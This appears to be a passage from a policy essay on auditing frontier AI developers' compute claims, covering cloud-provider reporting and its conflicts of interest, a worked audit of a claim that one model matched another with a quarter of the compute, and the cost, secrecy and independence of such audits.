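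A provider usually can't see how well a customer's model performs, whether the customer copied a competitor's answers to build it, or what the customer did on another company's machines. Anthropic rents from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX, so a regulator would have to combine reports from all four. Provider reports also fail as an outside check when Google, Microsoft or SpaceX trains a model in its own data centers, because the provider and the customer are the same company. A regulator would then need other evidence, such as chip makers' sales records and electricity meters.

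The provider's other interests create a second problem. Google competes with Anthropic and could learn from a detailed report when Anthropic's next model is due and how large it is. A duty to monitor customers would give cloud companies a respectable reason to look more closely at their partners' plans than they already do. Google also owns part of Anthropic, so it could be slow to report a violation because doing so would cost it money.

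Microsoft has similar interests in its own proposal. Large cloud companies can afford identity checks more easily than small ones. The government tests would be mandatory for "frontier-defining" models. This might exempt Microsoft's latest base model, which appears roughly equal to an older OpenAI model. Legislators should draft the thresholds themselves, although these interests do not make the proposal wrong.

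Reporting only to a government agency would keep the information from the provider's sales and research staff, if they could not see it before it was sent. That requires an information barrier, in which the people who prepare the reports work separately from those who build models or manage investments and do not answer to them. Outsiders would find such a barrier hard to verify, so it is safer for the provider to collect only a few fixed measurements, such as chip-hours and power use, and send them automatically. The customer should be able to see and dispute what the provider reported, and the agency could check a random sample against the customer's own logs.

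Even with these safeguards, a cloud company is better suited to supplying records than to judging a claim. Its logs are useful evidence of how much compute a customer used, but its opinion of the customer's model is worth little if the company owns part of the customer or sells a competing model.

### Auditing a claim about compute

Suppose Company A says that its base model performs as well as Company B's and used a quarter of the compute, much as Suleyman reportedly said of MAI-Base-2. The auditor has to define the claim's terms before seeing any results. "Performs as well" might mean that the two models' prediction scores on four agreed kinds of text differ by no more than 0.01. "Compute" might mean the number of operations in each model's final pretraining run.

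The auditor would then need these records from both companies:

| What the auditor has to establish | Records | Cross-check |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the final run | Logs of chips, hours and speed, and the numbers of active parameters and training tokens | Cloud bills, or electricity and chip purchase records for a company's own data center |
| Whether the model came only from that run | The model's starting state, copies saved during training, and the sources of its training data | The auditor repeats a short stretch of training from a saved copy |
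| Compute left out of the claim | Failed runs, preliminary experiments and any larger model whose output went into training | Total chip-hours over the period, compared with the runs on the list |
| Performance | A frozen copy of each base model | The auditor scores both on new text that neither company has seen |
| Selective reporting | Every comparison that Company A made between the two models | Staff interviews, and a second evaluator who repeats a random fifth of the tests |

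The third row can change the answer. If A used 1 unit of compute for its final run and 1 for experiments, while B used 4 for its final run and 2 for experiments, then A used a quarter as much as B for the final run but a third as much in total. Both ratios would be accurate, so the auditor should report both.

Measurement error also makes "a quarter" imprecise. If each company's compute is known to within 10 percent, a measured ratio of 25 percent could be anywhere from 20 to 31 percent. A small difference in performance widens the range further. Assume again that each doubling of compute lowers the score by 3.4 percent. If A's model scores 0.83 and B's 0.82, A would need about 27 percent more compute to match B's score. Allowing for both the measurement error and a performance gap of that size in either direction, A's method might need from 16 to 39 percent of B's compute to reach the same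 score.

If the records held up, the auditor could sign a statement like this:

> Company A's final pretraining run used 20 to 31 percent as many operations as Company B's. The two base models' scores on the four agreed texts differed by at most 0.01. The compute figures come from the companies' own logs, which matched their billing and power records to within 10 percent. The audit did not cover the finished products or examine whether Company A had learned from Company B's research.

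This is roughly a level 2 audit in AVERI's scheme, with more work on compute. Brundage and colleagues warn that at the lower levels auditors will probably have to take claims about compute on trust, because accounting for all of a company's chips is technically difficult. Checking one named run is easier than proving that no secret runs exist. But Company A gains by leaving work out of the total, so the auditor would still need to make the comparison with its total chip-hours.

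If Company A publicly compares its model with Company B's, B has made no claim of its own and has little reason to open its records to an auditor, especially if the result may embarrass it. If B refuses, the auditor can certify how much compute A used and how A's model scored, but not the comparison with B. A contract that gives one company access to the other's research could require both to cooperate with an audit if either makes a public comparison. Without B's cooperation, A would have to drop the comparison or admit that nobody had checked it.

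### Cost, secrecy and dependence

Cost is the weakest objection for large developers. Renting 16,000 chips for 38 days, as in the run Microsoft described, would cost about $44 million at an assumed $3 per chip-hour, so a $1 million audit would add about 2 percent. A levy of 0.01 percent on Anthropic's revenue, at its third-quarter rate, would raise about $6.8 million a year, enough for six audits at AVERI's minimum estimate for level 2. The objection is stronger for a small company, which might delay or cancel a product because it could not afford an audit. Regulators could limit mandatory audits to claims that appear in a prospectus or trigger a large payment.

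Secrecy is a more serious problem, though companies already show confidential records to accountants and potential buyers. An auditor can read the most sensitive logs on the company's premises and take away only the conclusions. Software can also let an evaluator test a model without the evaluator seeing its weights or the company seeing the tests. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried such a system, but only on small models that were not in commercial use.

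An audit's published result can reveal confidential information. If Company A has announced how much compute it used and the auditor publishes the exact ratio of A's compute to Company B's, anyone can calculate B's figure. The auditor could instead publish only that A used "less than a third" as much as B and give the full numbers to a regulator.

The shortage of auditors will take longer to solve. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people worldwide work full time on outside safety assessments of leading AI systems. METR has between 21 and 50 staff, Apollo Research has between 15 and 20, and the UK institute has more than 100 technical staff. Many of these assessors specialize in subjects such as deception or biological weapons, and that expertise is of little help in checking a training log. The people who best understand training runs tend to work for developers or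 own shares in them. Under AVERI's framework, such experts could assist with a narrow technical question if they disclosed their holdings, but they could not lead the audit.

Auditors also depend on developers for early access to models, as well as for fees. An auditor that embarrasses a company may lose access to its next model, and with it the work that builds the auditor's reputation. Legislators could solve this by giving accredited auditors a right of access that the company can't withdraw.

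Free computing power has a similar effect and is easier to overlook. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to have enough compute to run their tests, but credits from the audited company are a form of payment. Suppose an evaluator earns $5 million a year in fees, with $400,000, or 8 percent, coming from one developer. That share is below the usual limit of 10 or 15 percent. If the developer also provides $600,000 of credits, it supplies $1 million of the evaluator's $5.6 million in total resources, or 18 percent.

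Credits from a cloud company can create the same dependence even if the developer gives the evaluator nothing. An evaluator of Claude that runs its tests on free Amazon cloud credits relies on one of Anthropic's largest shareholders. Switching to Google or Microsoft would not help, since both have also invested in Anthropic. The central pool that pays the auditor should therefore also buy the computing power at the ordinary price or provide it from a public supercomputer.
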